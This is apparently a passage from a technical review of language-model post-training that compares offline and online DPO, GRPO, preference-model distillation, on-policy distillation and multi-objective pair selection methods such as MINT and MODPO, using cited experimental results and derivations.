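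### When a small student gains nothing from practice

Training on fresh replies is useful only if some of them are better than others. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every method used the same software, optimiser and training problems. The offline methods used pairs built from the model's own answers, and the online method was a version of GRPO with four answers per problem.

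| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% |

At 0.5 billion parameters, online training used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and did slightly worse. At 1.5 billion, it beat DPO by 8.9 points and supervised fine-tuning by 3.6, but took about six times as long to run as fine-tuning. Li attributes the change to the larger model's ability to write enough correct solutions to learn from. This is plausible because groups of solutions with identical rewards give GRPO no training signal. If every problem were equally hard, about 42 per cent of the smaller starting model's groups would be entirely correct or entirely wrong, compared with 23 per cent of the larger model's.

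The small model's results don't establish that online training is worse than DPO, because an accuracy of about 33 per cent on 1,319 test problems has a standard error of 1.3 points. They show no benefit from online training, which takes far more compute. The advantage at 1.5 billion parameters is better supported, since it held over three training runs with different random seeds.

GRPO's lead over DPO on GSM8K did not carry over to harder problems. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the five methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters all scored within 0.54 points of each other, and GRPO led DPO by only 0.08. Li suggests that GSM8K rewards well-formatted answers more than better reasoning. But scores under strict and lenient marking differed by less than 1.4 points at this size, so formatting probably accounts for little of the 8.9-point lead over DPO. The student models may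 have become better at the kind of problem they were trained on.

The experiment didn't regularise DPO and GRPO equally, since DPO used its usual reference policy with β = 0.1 and GRPO had no KL penalty. It also included no online method above 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses again in larger models. DPO scored below supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion but above it at 7 billion (83.9 per cent against 76.4), which is a good reason not to extrapolate from smaller models.

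The results also suggest that the choice of loss still matters. The best of the 20 DPO variants mentioned earlier scored 4.1 points higher than the original, a difference that was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons but not after. The online methods differed widely. A variant of GRPO that works with whole replies instead of tokens reached 39.6 per cent after one pass through the data, while another reached only 5.2 per cent after its training broke down. A poor online loss can therefore cancel the entire advantage of training on fresh replies.

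### How much comes from a separate preference model

Online and iterative methods usually add a separate model to judge replies, and this model could matter as much as the replies. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that it is a key reason why iterative DPO beats offline DPO when both start from the same preference data.

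The researchers trained a preference model from the same 2.8-billion-parameter starting model as the student, replacing the output layer with one that produces a single score. It predicted preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at identifying the best and worst of several new replies. In another test, with randomly flipped labels, the policy could memorise the false labels but the preference model could not. This supports the idea that a model that scores replies is harder to overfit than one that writes them.

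Their method, DP3O, passes the preference model's probabilities to the student without generating any new replies. If the preference model gives the chosen reply a probability p of winning, DP3O replaces DPO's target of 1 with

α + (1 − α) × p

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. This gives the student a finite margin to aim for even when each pair has only one label. In the four-reply example with β = 0.1, if the preference model gives C a probability of 0.62 of beating D, DP3O with α = 0 aims for the correct margin of 5. With α = 0.5 it aims for a probability of 0.81 and a margin of about 14.5.

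In the main experiment, a larger reward model supplied the original labels. It also compared each student's replies with those of the starting model and with the chosen replies in the dataset.

| Training | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but it closed only half of the gap. The other half may come from iterative DPO's fresh replies, or from its picking the best and worst of eight replies for each pair, which the offline runs couldn't do. Iterative DPO used three rounds of new replies, so we can't tell from this comparison how much fully online training would have added.

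Having a preference model cannot explain all of DP3O's gain either. Fisch and colleagues' method, which fits score gaps, also learns from a preference model, but it reached only 64.6 per cent here, barely above DPO. The earlier experiment with shuffled online data is further evidence that the preference model is not the main source of the gain. Those students received a separate preference model's labels on exactly the replies an online student had seen, and most of them still fell behind. A preference model probably helps offline training by replacing overconfident labels with probabilities, while fresh replies help for a different reason.

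### When the scorer is unreliable

A student trained online with an unreliable preference model can end up worse than one trained offline. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels before training their preference model. With 30 per cent flipped, DP3O won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, ahead of iterative DPO at 54.4 and offline DPO at 49.1. With 45 per cent flipped, which made the labels close to random, offline DPO still won 37.6 per cent. Iterative DPO fell from 19.3 per cent after its first round to 11.3 after its third, and its replies scored well below those of the starting model. Iterative DPO treats the preference model's choice of best and worst reply as certain, so each round probably adds new mistakes to those the student has already learned.

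Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found that offline DPO outperformed online DPO even with an ordinary reward model. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs of its own replies and tested it on seven Danish datasets. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points, and the gain persisted. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more during training. They argue that online training creates a feedback loop in which the student increasingly exploits the reward model's biases, while offline training uses the reward model only to judge replies from the starting model.

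Offline and online training used the same starting model and reward model, but offline training selected each pair from 64 replies and online training from only 16, because of limited compute. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 64 replies would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the offline student had better examples. The difference between the students was also small, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method.

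They still stress that the student should write its own training replies, even if only once. When a smaller model wrote them instead, the gains across languages were usually smaller. But the difference was small in the multilingual runs, where the average improvement across the seven languages, weighted equally, was about 0.4 points with the student's replies and 0.2 with the smaller model's. In Danish, the smaller model's replies worked better, with a gain of 1.7 points against 1.1. The smaller model was also weaker, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of which model wrote the replies from the effect of their quality.

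Benchmark accuracy is also an uncertain measure of distillation, because a student that copies a biased reward model's preferences more faithfully can score worse. For a developer who wants to reproduce a judge's behaviour, a more relevant test would be to have that judge score each student's new replies, and to use other judges to check whether the behaviour was worth copying.

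## Experiments in which a student learns from a teacher

A student trained to imitate stored text learns to continue what the teacher wrote, but after training it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

### How one mistake can lead to many

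Call the reply so far the prefix. Suppose that on the teacher's prefixes, the student picks a wrong token with probability ε. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the student in unfamiliar territory and it gets every later token wrong too. The first mistake falls on token t with probability at most ε, and in a reply of T tokens it spoils T − t + 1 of them. Adding this up over all positions, the expected number of wrong tokens is at most

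ε × T(T + 1) / 2

Researchers in imitation learning usually give the bound in the looser form T²ε, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell did in 2011. With ε = 0.001, this worst-case student gets about 5 tokens wrong in a 100-token reply and about 370 in a 1,000-token reply, so a reply ten times as long contains 75 times as many errors.

Real students should do better than this bound. It measures ε only on the teacher's prefixes and assumes nothing about the student elsewhere, so it allows for a student that never recovers from an error. It also counts every departure from the teacher as an error, though two models can word the same idea differently without harm. And it adds a separate loss for each wrong token. If a judge instead scores the whole reply between 0 and 1, a bad reply can lose at most 1 point, and the expected loss is at most Tε, which grows linearly with length.

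In DAgger, the remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, the student acts and the teacher provides the actions it would have taken in the situations the student reaches. If the student's error rate on its own prefixes is ε, and a single wrong token adds at most u to the cost when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, the expected extra cost is at most uTε. When the teacher can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small and the quadratic growth disappears. When one mistake ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for imitation alone.

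On-policy training can also help when the teacher's demonstrations are noisy. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sriraman and colleagues that the number of stored replies needed to match the noise-free teacher can grow exponentially with length. An on-policy method that uses knowledge of how the noise arises needs only polynomially many examples.

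### Preference pairs that involve a teacher

Zephyr, a chat model from 2023, popularised DPO as a distillation method. According to *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025), Zephyr's developers collected replies from several language models, had GPT-4 rank them, and used DPO to train the student on the ranked replies. The student therefore learned which reply GPT-4 judged better, but not by how much.

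In *daDPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the teacher was Vicuna-7B, and the students were copies of it with 20 or 50 per cent of the parameters removed. For each of 49,839 prompts, the teacher wrote the chosen reply and the student wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two replies, because the method assumes that the teacher is optimal. The student first imitated the teacher's replies and then trained with DPO.

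Their new method, daDPO, also uses the teacher's probabilities. It adds a second KL penalty to the standard objective, so that the student pays β₁ for drifting from the reference policy and β₂ for drifting from the teacher. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref^(β₁ / (β₁ + β₂)) × π_T^(β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)) × exp(r / (β₁ + β₂))

The first two factors form a weighted geometric mean of the reference policy and the teacher. The rest of the derivation is the same as for DPO, with this mean in place of π_ref. The results below are for the student with 20 per cent of its parameters removed.

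| Training | Wins minus losses against the teacher | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −50.6% | 26.8% |
| Imitation | −40.0% | 44.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | −31.0% | 50.9% |
| Imitation, then DPO with the teacher as reference policy | −9.0% | 53.7% |
| Imitation, then daDPO | −7.3% | 54.0% |

GPT-4o judged the replies. In the direct comparison with the teacher, which used 300 prompts like those in training, ordinary DPO gained 9 points over imitation, and using the teacher's probabilities added almost 24 more. This suggests that the stored choices left out much of what the student could learn from the teacher. But on AlpacaEval, which compares replies with those of an older model, the probabilities added only 3 points, and each score has an error of about 1.8. For the student that had half its parameters removed, using the teacher as the only reference policy gave slightly worse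 results than ordinary DPO.

Gao and colleagues train a teacher on preference pairs, then transfer what it learned to a student. They train one copy of the teacher with DPO on pairs from an existing dataset and leave another copy unchanged. The student writes replies, which they store. At every position in these replies, they give each possible next token the score log(π_DPO / π_before), which is positive if DPO made the teacher more likely to choose that token. The student learns to favour high-scoring tokens while imitating a set of reference answers. It needs the reference answers because the scores alone would reward it for putting all its probability on the highest-scoring token at each position. Feng and colleagues use the same log-ratio as a reward in the method described earlier.

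DPO alone raised the 7-billion-parameter teacher's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale for conversation, by 0.34. It raised a 1.8-billion-parameter student's score by only 0.07 and lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter student's score by 0.02. The full version of Gao and colleagues' method raised the two students' scores by 0.60 and 0.21. That version also first trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on both the chosen and the rejected replies, so the token scores may account for only part of the gain.

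### What a pair of teacher and student replies teaches

If the teacher's reply is always labelled as preferred, the label shows only whether the teacher or the student wrote it. The teacher's replies may be better than the student's, but they may also be longer, more formal or more heavily formatted, and DPO cannot separate quality from these other differences.

A short calculation shows what the student should learn. Suppose the teacher π_T writes one reply and the untrained student π_0 writes the other. For two replies a and b, the odds that the teacher wrote a and the student wrote b, rather than the other way round, are

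[π_T(a) / π_0(a)] ÷ [π_T(b) / π_0(b)]

The DPO loss is lowest when the student's implicit rewards reproduce these odds. With enough pairs and a flexible enough student, training therefore ends at a policy proportional to

π_ref × (π_T / π_0)^(1/β)

If the reference policy is the untrained student and β is 1, the trained student matches the teacher. With the common setting β = 0.1, the ratio of the teacher's probability to the untrained student's is raised to the tenth power, and the trained student overshoots. Suppose the two models differ only in length, with the teacher writing long replies 60 per cent of the time and the untrained student 40 per cent. The trained student would write long replies more than 99.9 per cent of the time. DPO exaggerates any trait that the teacher shows more often than the untrained student, whether or not the trait makes replies better.

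In practice the drift can be worse, because long replies rarely occur twice and so the labels are one-sided. Using the teacher as the reference policy doesn't remove the problem, because training would still push a student that already matched the teacher away from its own old replies. A developer could test for the effect by matching the replies in each pair for length and format, or by having a judge label them without knowing which came from the teacher.

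Another way to reduce the confusion is to have one model write both replies. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) did this with the replies a teacher had produced during its own training with GRPO. Developers normally throw these replies away. A program had already marked each one right or wrong, so a right and a wrong reply to the same problem made a preference pair. Because the teacher wrote both, the student should learn more about correctness and less about style, although wrong replies may still differ from right ones in length.

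These pairs pose a difficulty because the student wrote neither reply. For most of the five students, which had between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters, DPO on carefully selected pairs worked at least as well as imitating the correct replies. It failed for Gemma-2-2B, which initially assigned the teacher's correct replies a very low probability. Imitating solutions to the easiest problems before DPO raised this student's accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 from 4.3 to 17.1 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues recommend imitation on problems the teacher always solved, followed by DPO on problems it sometimes solved.

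They compared this recipe with the usual procedure, in which the finished teacher writes new solutions and the student imitates the correct ones. Averaged over students and benchmarks, the recipe scored 0.37 points lower in mathematics and 0.89 higher in coding, and it avoided generating 58 million tokens in the main mathematics experiment. The selection of replies mattered, since imitating correct replies drawn at random from the archive scored 1.95 points below the usual procedure in mathematics and 4.44 below it in coding. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences between students may be due to chance.

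### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

Thinking Machines measured how much computation on-policy distillation saves. It started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate solutions to 400,000 problems and scored 60 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. By extrapolation, imitation would have required about 2 million problems to reach the same score.

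On this estimate, on-policy distillation needs 9 times less computation if the teacher's solutions already exist, and about 30 times less if the teacher has to generate them. The ratios assume that imitation would have kept improving at the same rate, which nobody tested. They also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the run used a smaller one that worked slightly better.

A second experiment compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. The saving applies only to the second model, because the teacher had to be trained first. The student and teacher also began as the same model, which probably made the teacher's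 behaviour unusually easy to learn.

The student learned quickly because the teacher graded every token. In another run, the student trained on 5,120 of its own solutions to a single mathematics problem and came close to the teacher's score on the AIME. If the reward had depended only on whether the final answer was right, the student might have memorised that answer.

On-policy distillation can also restore lost behaviour. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 per cent. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to distil the trained model, which raised the score for following instructions to 83 per cent and the score on the documents to 41 per cent.

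The methods above require the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. The method in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the teacher's text. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own replies with eight from the current student and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It then checks every student reply against each criterion without being shown which model wrote it. GRPO trains the student using the weighted share of criteria that each reply meets as the reward.

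With the same student, teacher and problems, the rubric method averaged 45.9 per cent on four competition tests. Ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 32.8 per cent, and imitation of stored teacher replies 17.3. The untrained student scored 15.6 and the teacher 56.5.

Hong and colleagues explain this partly by what the teacher's probabilities measure. On a fixed set of student replies, they checked how often a right reply outscored a wrong one. The rubric scored the right reply higher about 90 per cent of the time, but the teacher's log-likelihood did so only about 35 per cent of the time. A teacher can assign a higher probability to a fluent mistake than to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style. But this test doesn't quite measure the signal in on-policy distillation, which also subtracts the student's log-probability. A right reply that is unlikely under the teacher can still get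 a positive grade if it is even less likely under the student.

The rubric may also matter less than it seems to. In runs with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the untrained student scored 24.2 per cent on the AIME. Training it with one overall score from the teacher per reply raised this to 62.5, and training it with rubrics raised it to 65.0. Most of the gain therefore came from having a strong model score fresh replies. Rubrics based on only one teacher reply gave 47.1, compared with 60.8 for rubrics that the teacher wrote without seeing any replies. The single-reply rubrics presumably penalised other valid ways to solve the problem.

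The student trained on rubrics also became less similar to the teacher at the level of individual tokens as its accuracy rose. A rubric reward is therefore fine for teaching a student to solve problems, but the wrong choice for a developer who wants to copy the teacher's manner.

### Whose text, and which direction of the KL divergence?

Most of these comparisons change both the loss and which model writes the training text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the two separately. They trained 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, using text written by either the teacher or the student. The loss at each position was either the reverse KL, which averages over the student's next-token probabilities, or the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's.

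The best setting with the teacher's text averaged 73 per cent accuracy, and the best with the student's text averaged 72. The direction of the KL divergence made more difference than whose text was used. Accuracy was between 71 and 73 per cent for every combination of text source and learning rate with the forward KL, but ranged from 35 to 72 per cent with the reverse KL.

The gradients explain why. At a given prefix, training on the forward KL pushes a token's logit by

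π_T − π

and training on the reverse KL pushes it by

π × [log(π_T / π) + KL(π ‖ π_T)]

Suppose the teacher gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, but the student gives one of them only 0.001. The forward KL pushes that token up by 0.499 and the reverse KL by 0.007, about 70 times less. A student that trains on the reverse KL therefore learns little about tokens it would hardly ever write, and the teacher's text contains many of them. In a further arithmetic experiment at the lower learning rate, the reverse KL did much better on the student's text than on the teacher's, while the forward KL did well on both and on a range of mixtures.

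Piskorz and colleagues did find that students trained on their own text performed 10 to 15 per cent better on a harder version of the arithmetic task, with either loss. This advantage did not reliably survive later reinforcement learning. The replies in the main experiments were also short, averaging 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. In a test with solutions averaging 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with the reverse KL gave the best accuracy, but each setting had only one run.

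Their most useful result for copying behaviour came from telling the teacher to reason in Spanish and checking whether the student picked up the habit. The student did so almost completely in every setting except when it trained on its own text with the reverse KL. This was probably because the student began in English, and even this teacher assigned high probability to English continuations after an English opening. That setting is the standard form of on-policy distillation, which can therefore fail to pass on a trait that the student never shows. This is welcome if the trait is an accident of the teacher's style, but a serious defect if the developer wanted to copy it.

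Di and colleagues studied which target distribution each direction of the KL divergence gives when a student learns from several teachers. The forward KL gives a weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities, and the reverse KL gives a weighted geometric mean. The two targets are the same when there is only one teacher. But if training also keeps the student close to its starting model, that model can count as a second teacher, and the difference then applies to most practical runs.

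In an example with ten possible replies, an expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the right reply a probability of 0.99. If the other teacher gives all ten replies equal probability, the geometric mean gives the right reply 0.98 and the ordinary average gives it 0.90. If the other teacher instead gives the right reply a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the geometric mean falls to about 0.38, while the average is still 0.89. Probabilities this small are quite normal for long replies.

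Di and colleagues suggest that the first case helps to explain reports that on-policy training preserves old skills better. Piskorz and colleagues found little sign of this advantage when they controlled the learning rate. Whoever wrote the text, average scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher rate. These measurements are better evidence about ordinary training than an analysis of the ideal endpoint, though they cover only small students with a single teacher.

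Long replies create another problem for the geometric mean. In one of Di and colleagues' examples, an expert chooses the right first token 99 per cent of the time, and the second teacher, with weight 0.1, chooses at random. After the right token, the expert strongly favours particular continuations, and after the wrong one, it gives them all equal probability. The geometric mean of whole replies gives extra weight to openings with many equally likely continuations, so for replies of 100 tokens it picks the right first token only 11 per cent of the time. However, many implementations, including Thinking Machines', train each token only on its own grade and ignore what follows. A student trained this way should still choose correctly about 98 per cent of the time here.

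### Fresh replies or stored ones?

A student can write all its replies before training, or write fresh ones throughout. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, compared the two methods for 17 pairs of student and teacher. In the first method, they stored the student's replies and the teacher's log-probabilities for them, but recomputed the student's own log-probabilities at every step, so each token's grade still changed as the student learned.

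Stored replies did better for 14 of the 17 pairs, judged by average accuracy over the course of training, and reduced training time by a factor of up to 11.4. The advantage depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured this by taking each model's 64 likeliest next tokens at every position and calculating the share that appeared on both lists. These are five of the 17 pairs:

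| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Lead of stored replies at the end, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B, thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | −0.1 |

The largest gain that Zhao and colleagues report is 13.6 points. This matches a comparison for the second pair in which the length limit for fresh replies was four times the limit for stored ones. When the limits were equal, the lead was 9.5 points.

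Their explanation adds to the theory of compounding errors that a language model may be a poor guide to text unlike its own, whereas DAgger assumes the teacher can give good guidance wherever the student ends up. In poorly matched pairs, the student's fresh replies grew longer during training and drifted further from what the teacher would write. Raising the limit on reply length made on-policy distillation worse for a poorly matched pair and better for a well-matched one. Cutting replies short did not solve the problem, because students trained on only the first quarter of each stored reply learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

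In both pairs that Zhao and colleagues tested, stored text written by the teacher did worse than stored text written by the student. However, their loss estimated the reverse KL from the tokens in the text, and that estimate is valid only if the student wrote those tokens. This put the teacher's text at a disadvantage. It might have done as well as the student's text with the forward KL, so the apparent conflict with the results of Piskorz and colleagues may not be real.

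The student doesn't always have to write the training replies. If the teacher's full probabilities are available and replies are short, training with the forward KL on the teacher's text seems to work as well, and it may be better for a trait that the student never shows. The case for training on the student's own text is stronger with the reverse KL, with long solutions, and when the student will face harder problems than those in training. DPO on the teacher's text can also work, provided the student already gives the chosen replies a reasonably high probability.

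The evidence that the student must keep generating new replies during training is weaker still. In the main comparisons, training lasted only about 100 steps, so the stored replies were never very old. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing replies every 100 steps was enough for mathematics. Fresh replies worked better than stored ones when the student was a base model, whose first attempts were too poor to learn from. When student and teacher were well matched, switching from stored to fresh replies at the end of training closed most of the remaining gap. When they were poorly matched, the same switch lowered the student's performance to the level reached with fresh replies alone.

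These results don't justify storing preference pairs in the same way. In distillation, a token's grade shrinks to zero as the student's probability approaches the teacher's, so an old reply stops changing the student once the student has learned from it. But the label on a stored pair never changes, and if one reply always wins, DPO keeps widening the margin between the two. This may be why students fell behind when Tang and colleagues trained them on shuffled pairs from an online run, while students trained on stored replies with up-to-date grades often did not.

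## Experiments that put several objectives into offline pairs

When a judge scores replies on several qualities, a developer using DPO has to combine the scores and use the result to choose between replies. For the person who has lost a job, adding the help and warmth scores ranks B first, taking the lower of the two scores ranks C first, and both rules rank D last. If the developer stores only the best and worst replies as a pair, both rules mark D as rejected, but the sum marks B as chosen and the minimum marks C.

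That difference has a large effect on the toy student with one logit per reply. If training on C over D stops at a margin of 5, the student writes C 69 per cent of the time and averages 0.50 on the minimum. If training on B over D stops at the same margin, the student writes B 85 per cent of the time and averages 0.38.

### Balance in every reply or balance on average

A developer who wants to raise the weaker score could mean the per-reply minimum or the minimum of averages. The per-reply minimum takes the lower score of each reply and averages those. The minimum of averages first averages each quality's score over all the student's replies, then takes the lower average.

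Suppose a student writes A half the time and B half the time. The lower scores of these replies are 0.2 and 0.4, so the per-reply minimum averages 0.30. The student averages 0.55 for help and 0.65 for warmth, so the minimum of the averages is 0.55. The averages are fairly balanced even though each reply scores much lower on one objective than on the other.

The two targets also favour different students. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a student that always writes C scores 0.60 on both. One that writes A 42 per cent of the time and B 58 per cent scores 0.61 on the minimum of averages, slightly better than the C student, but only 0.32 on the per-reply minimum. With the KL penalty and β = 0.1, the best students are:

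| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-reply minimum | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.2% |
| Minimum of averages | 35% | 49% | 16% | 0.1% |

The per-reply minimum makes more sense for advice, because a person who asks once doesn't benefit from the warmth of someone else's reply. The minimum of averages suits requirements on a service as a whole, such as a limit on average length.

Choices between single replies can encode the per-reply minimum because each reply's minimum is a fixed number. A judge can compare two replies' minimums without knowing anything about the student, and the comparison stays correct throughout training. As with a single objective, the labels don't record how far apart the two numbers are.

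Under the minimum of averages, the value of a reply depends on what else the student writes. The reference policy averages 0.465 for help and 0.67 for warmth, so at first only more help raises the minimum, and B is better than A. Once the student writes B nearly all the time, warmth has the lower average and A is better. A stored label that marks B as better is therefore right at the start of training and wrong later.

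A weighted sum with fixed weights would produce the right student if the developer knew the weights in advance. In the example, weights of about 0.49 on help and 0.51 on warmth give the same best policy as the minimum of averages. But these weights depend on β, the reference policy, and all the scores, so training has to find them by estimating the student's averages and giving more weight to whichever quality is behind.

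No choice of weights reproduces the result of the per-reply minimum in this example, because no weighted sum ranks C first. A beats C whenever the weight on help is below 0.43, and B beats C whenever it is above 0.40. At β = 0.1, the best policy for a weighted sum writes C at most 16 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent before training. A developer who wants C has to score each reply with a rule other than a weighted sum before combining anything across replies.

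### MINT: choosing pairs by the weaker score

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, did this with ordinary DPO and changed only how they selected the pairs. They describe the possible rules as a family of means. For two scores a and b, the mean with parameter p is

M_p(a, b) = ((a^p + b^p) / 2)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls, the lower score counts for more, and in the limit p → −∞ the formula becomes the minimum, which is what MINT uses. In the four-reply example, B wins for every p above 0 and C wins for every p below 0. They tie in the limit p → 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean.

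The researchers tested MINT on emotional support and on haggling over second-hand goods, using 300 human conversations for each. At every turn by the supporter or seller, the reference policy wrote eight candidate replies. To make the candidates differ, the researchers added instructions that steered some towards the task and others towards rapport, then removed these instructions before training.

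A frozen Llama-3.1-8B model then scored each candidate from 0 to 1 on two qualities. For emotional support, these were practical help and emotional comfort. For negotiation, they were the seller's advantage and the warmth of the language. Each score was a weighted average of three criteria. The judge's instructions separated the two qualities, so that a curt message closing a good deal would score low on warmth.

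Each candidate reply had two scores. The chosen reply was the candidate whose lower score was highest, with ties going to the higher sum, and the rejected reply was the one whose lower score was lowest. The researchers discarded a turn if the two replies' lower scores differed by less than 0.25, which left 1,956 training pairs for emotional support and 725 for negotiation. They ran a single offline round of DPO with β = 0.1, starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for emotional support and from Gemma-3-27B, without prior fine-tuning, for negotiation.

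In the main test, each model wrote one reply at each point in held-out human conversations, and the same judge scored it. In emotional support, over 406 turns, practical help rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and comfort from 0.47 to 0.71. The lower of each reply's two scores rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64, and the average gap between them fell from 0.26 to 0.16. In negotiation, over 103 turns, the average lower score rose from 0.583 to 0.657 and the average gap fell from 0.177 to 0.135.

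The researchers also had each model hold 30 full conversations with a simulated partner. The table gives MINT's lead on the per-reply minimum:

| Comparison | First turn | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, against the fine-tuned starting model | +0.235 | +0.145 |
| Emotional support, against the model before fine-tuning | +0.328 | −0.023 |
| Negotiation, against the starting model | +0.077 | +0.001 |

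So the gain lasted in emotional support and faded in negotiation. But it lasted only in comparison with the fine-tuned model that DPO started from, which got much worse as conversations went on. The model from before fine-tuning caught up with MINT by the fifth turn, and over ten turns the student trained with fine-tuning and then DPO was no better than that original model.

Tu and colleagues conclude that MINT helps in proportion to how unbalanced the reference policy is, and for as long as it stays unbalanced. Their results by conversation length don't fit this well. In negotiation, the reference policy's average gap between the two scores grew from 0.136 over the first three turns to 0.292 over all eight, yet MINT's lead shrank from 0.025 to 0.001. In emotional support, MINT had a larger gap than its starting model over the full ten turns (0.239 against 0.196), and its minimum was higher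 because both of its scores were higher. The lasting gain may therefore come more from generally better replies than from better balance.

The experiment can't settle this, because it includes no student trained on pairs chosen by the sum. Training on the best and worst of eight candidates could well raise both scores under either rule. The paper describes the rejected candidate as the most lopsided one, but the lowest minimum can also belong to a reply like D, which is poor on both qualities. A pair that rejects such a reply teaches the student about general quality but little about balance. The researchers had stored every candidate with its scores, so they could have built pairs by the sum without generating or judging anything new.

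There is also no online student. The algorithm can run for several rounds, with the improved student generating new candidates each time, but every experiment used one round.

The same judge selected the pairs and graded the results. Its scores fairly measure how well the student learned to write replies that judge rates highly, but they are weak evidence that a distressed person would find the replies better. They also don't support the claim that MINT's replies surpass those of human supporters, since the judge is a small language model and may give higher scores to text written by language models.

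The results show that one offline round, with at most about 2,000 pairs, can raise the per-reply minimum of a judge's scores on conversations the student has not seen. They don't show that the minimum is a better selection rule than the sum, or that offline pairs convey as much about the target as online scoring would.

### Other places to put the trade-off

Four earlier or contemporary methods also train on stored replies, but they build the trade-off between objectives into the loss, a constraint or the prompt. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which uses a weighted sum of the objectives. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO; Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum average for every objective but one. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and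 colleagues, 2024) combines helpfulness with a safety label, and *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets the user request a score for each objective.

| Method | What training favours, besides staying near the reference policy | What it needs beyond one choice per pair | How a developer changes the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | Replies with a high lower score | A score on every quality for each candidate | Select new pairs from the stored scores and retrain |
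| MODPO | A high weighted sum of rewards | A reward model for every objective but one | Retrain the student with new weights and the same reward models |
| MOPO | A high average on one objective, with floors under the other averages | A separate choice for each objective | Retrain with new floors |
| Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization | A high product of a safety term and a helpfulness term | A safety label for each reply | Change constants in the loss and retrain |
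| Controllable Preference Optimization | Scores close to the requested ones, and high scores on the rest | A score on every objective for each stored reply | Change the request in the prompt |

### MODPO and its comparison with reinforcement learning

MODPO maximises the standard objective with a weighted sum of rewards in place of a single reward. It trains on stored choices for one objective, k, and uses reward models for the others. For the best policy, βm equals the weighted sum of all the reward gaps between the two replies. Solving for the gap in objective k and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

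−log σ([βm − Σ w_j (r_j(x, y_w) − r_j(x, y_l))] / w_k)

The sum runs over every objective except k, and the weights w add up to 1.

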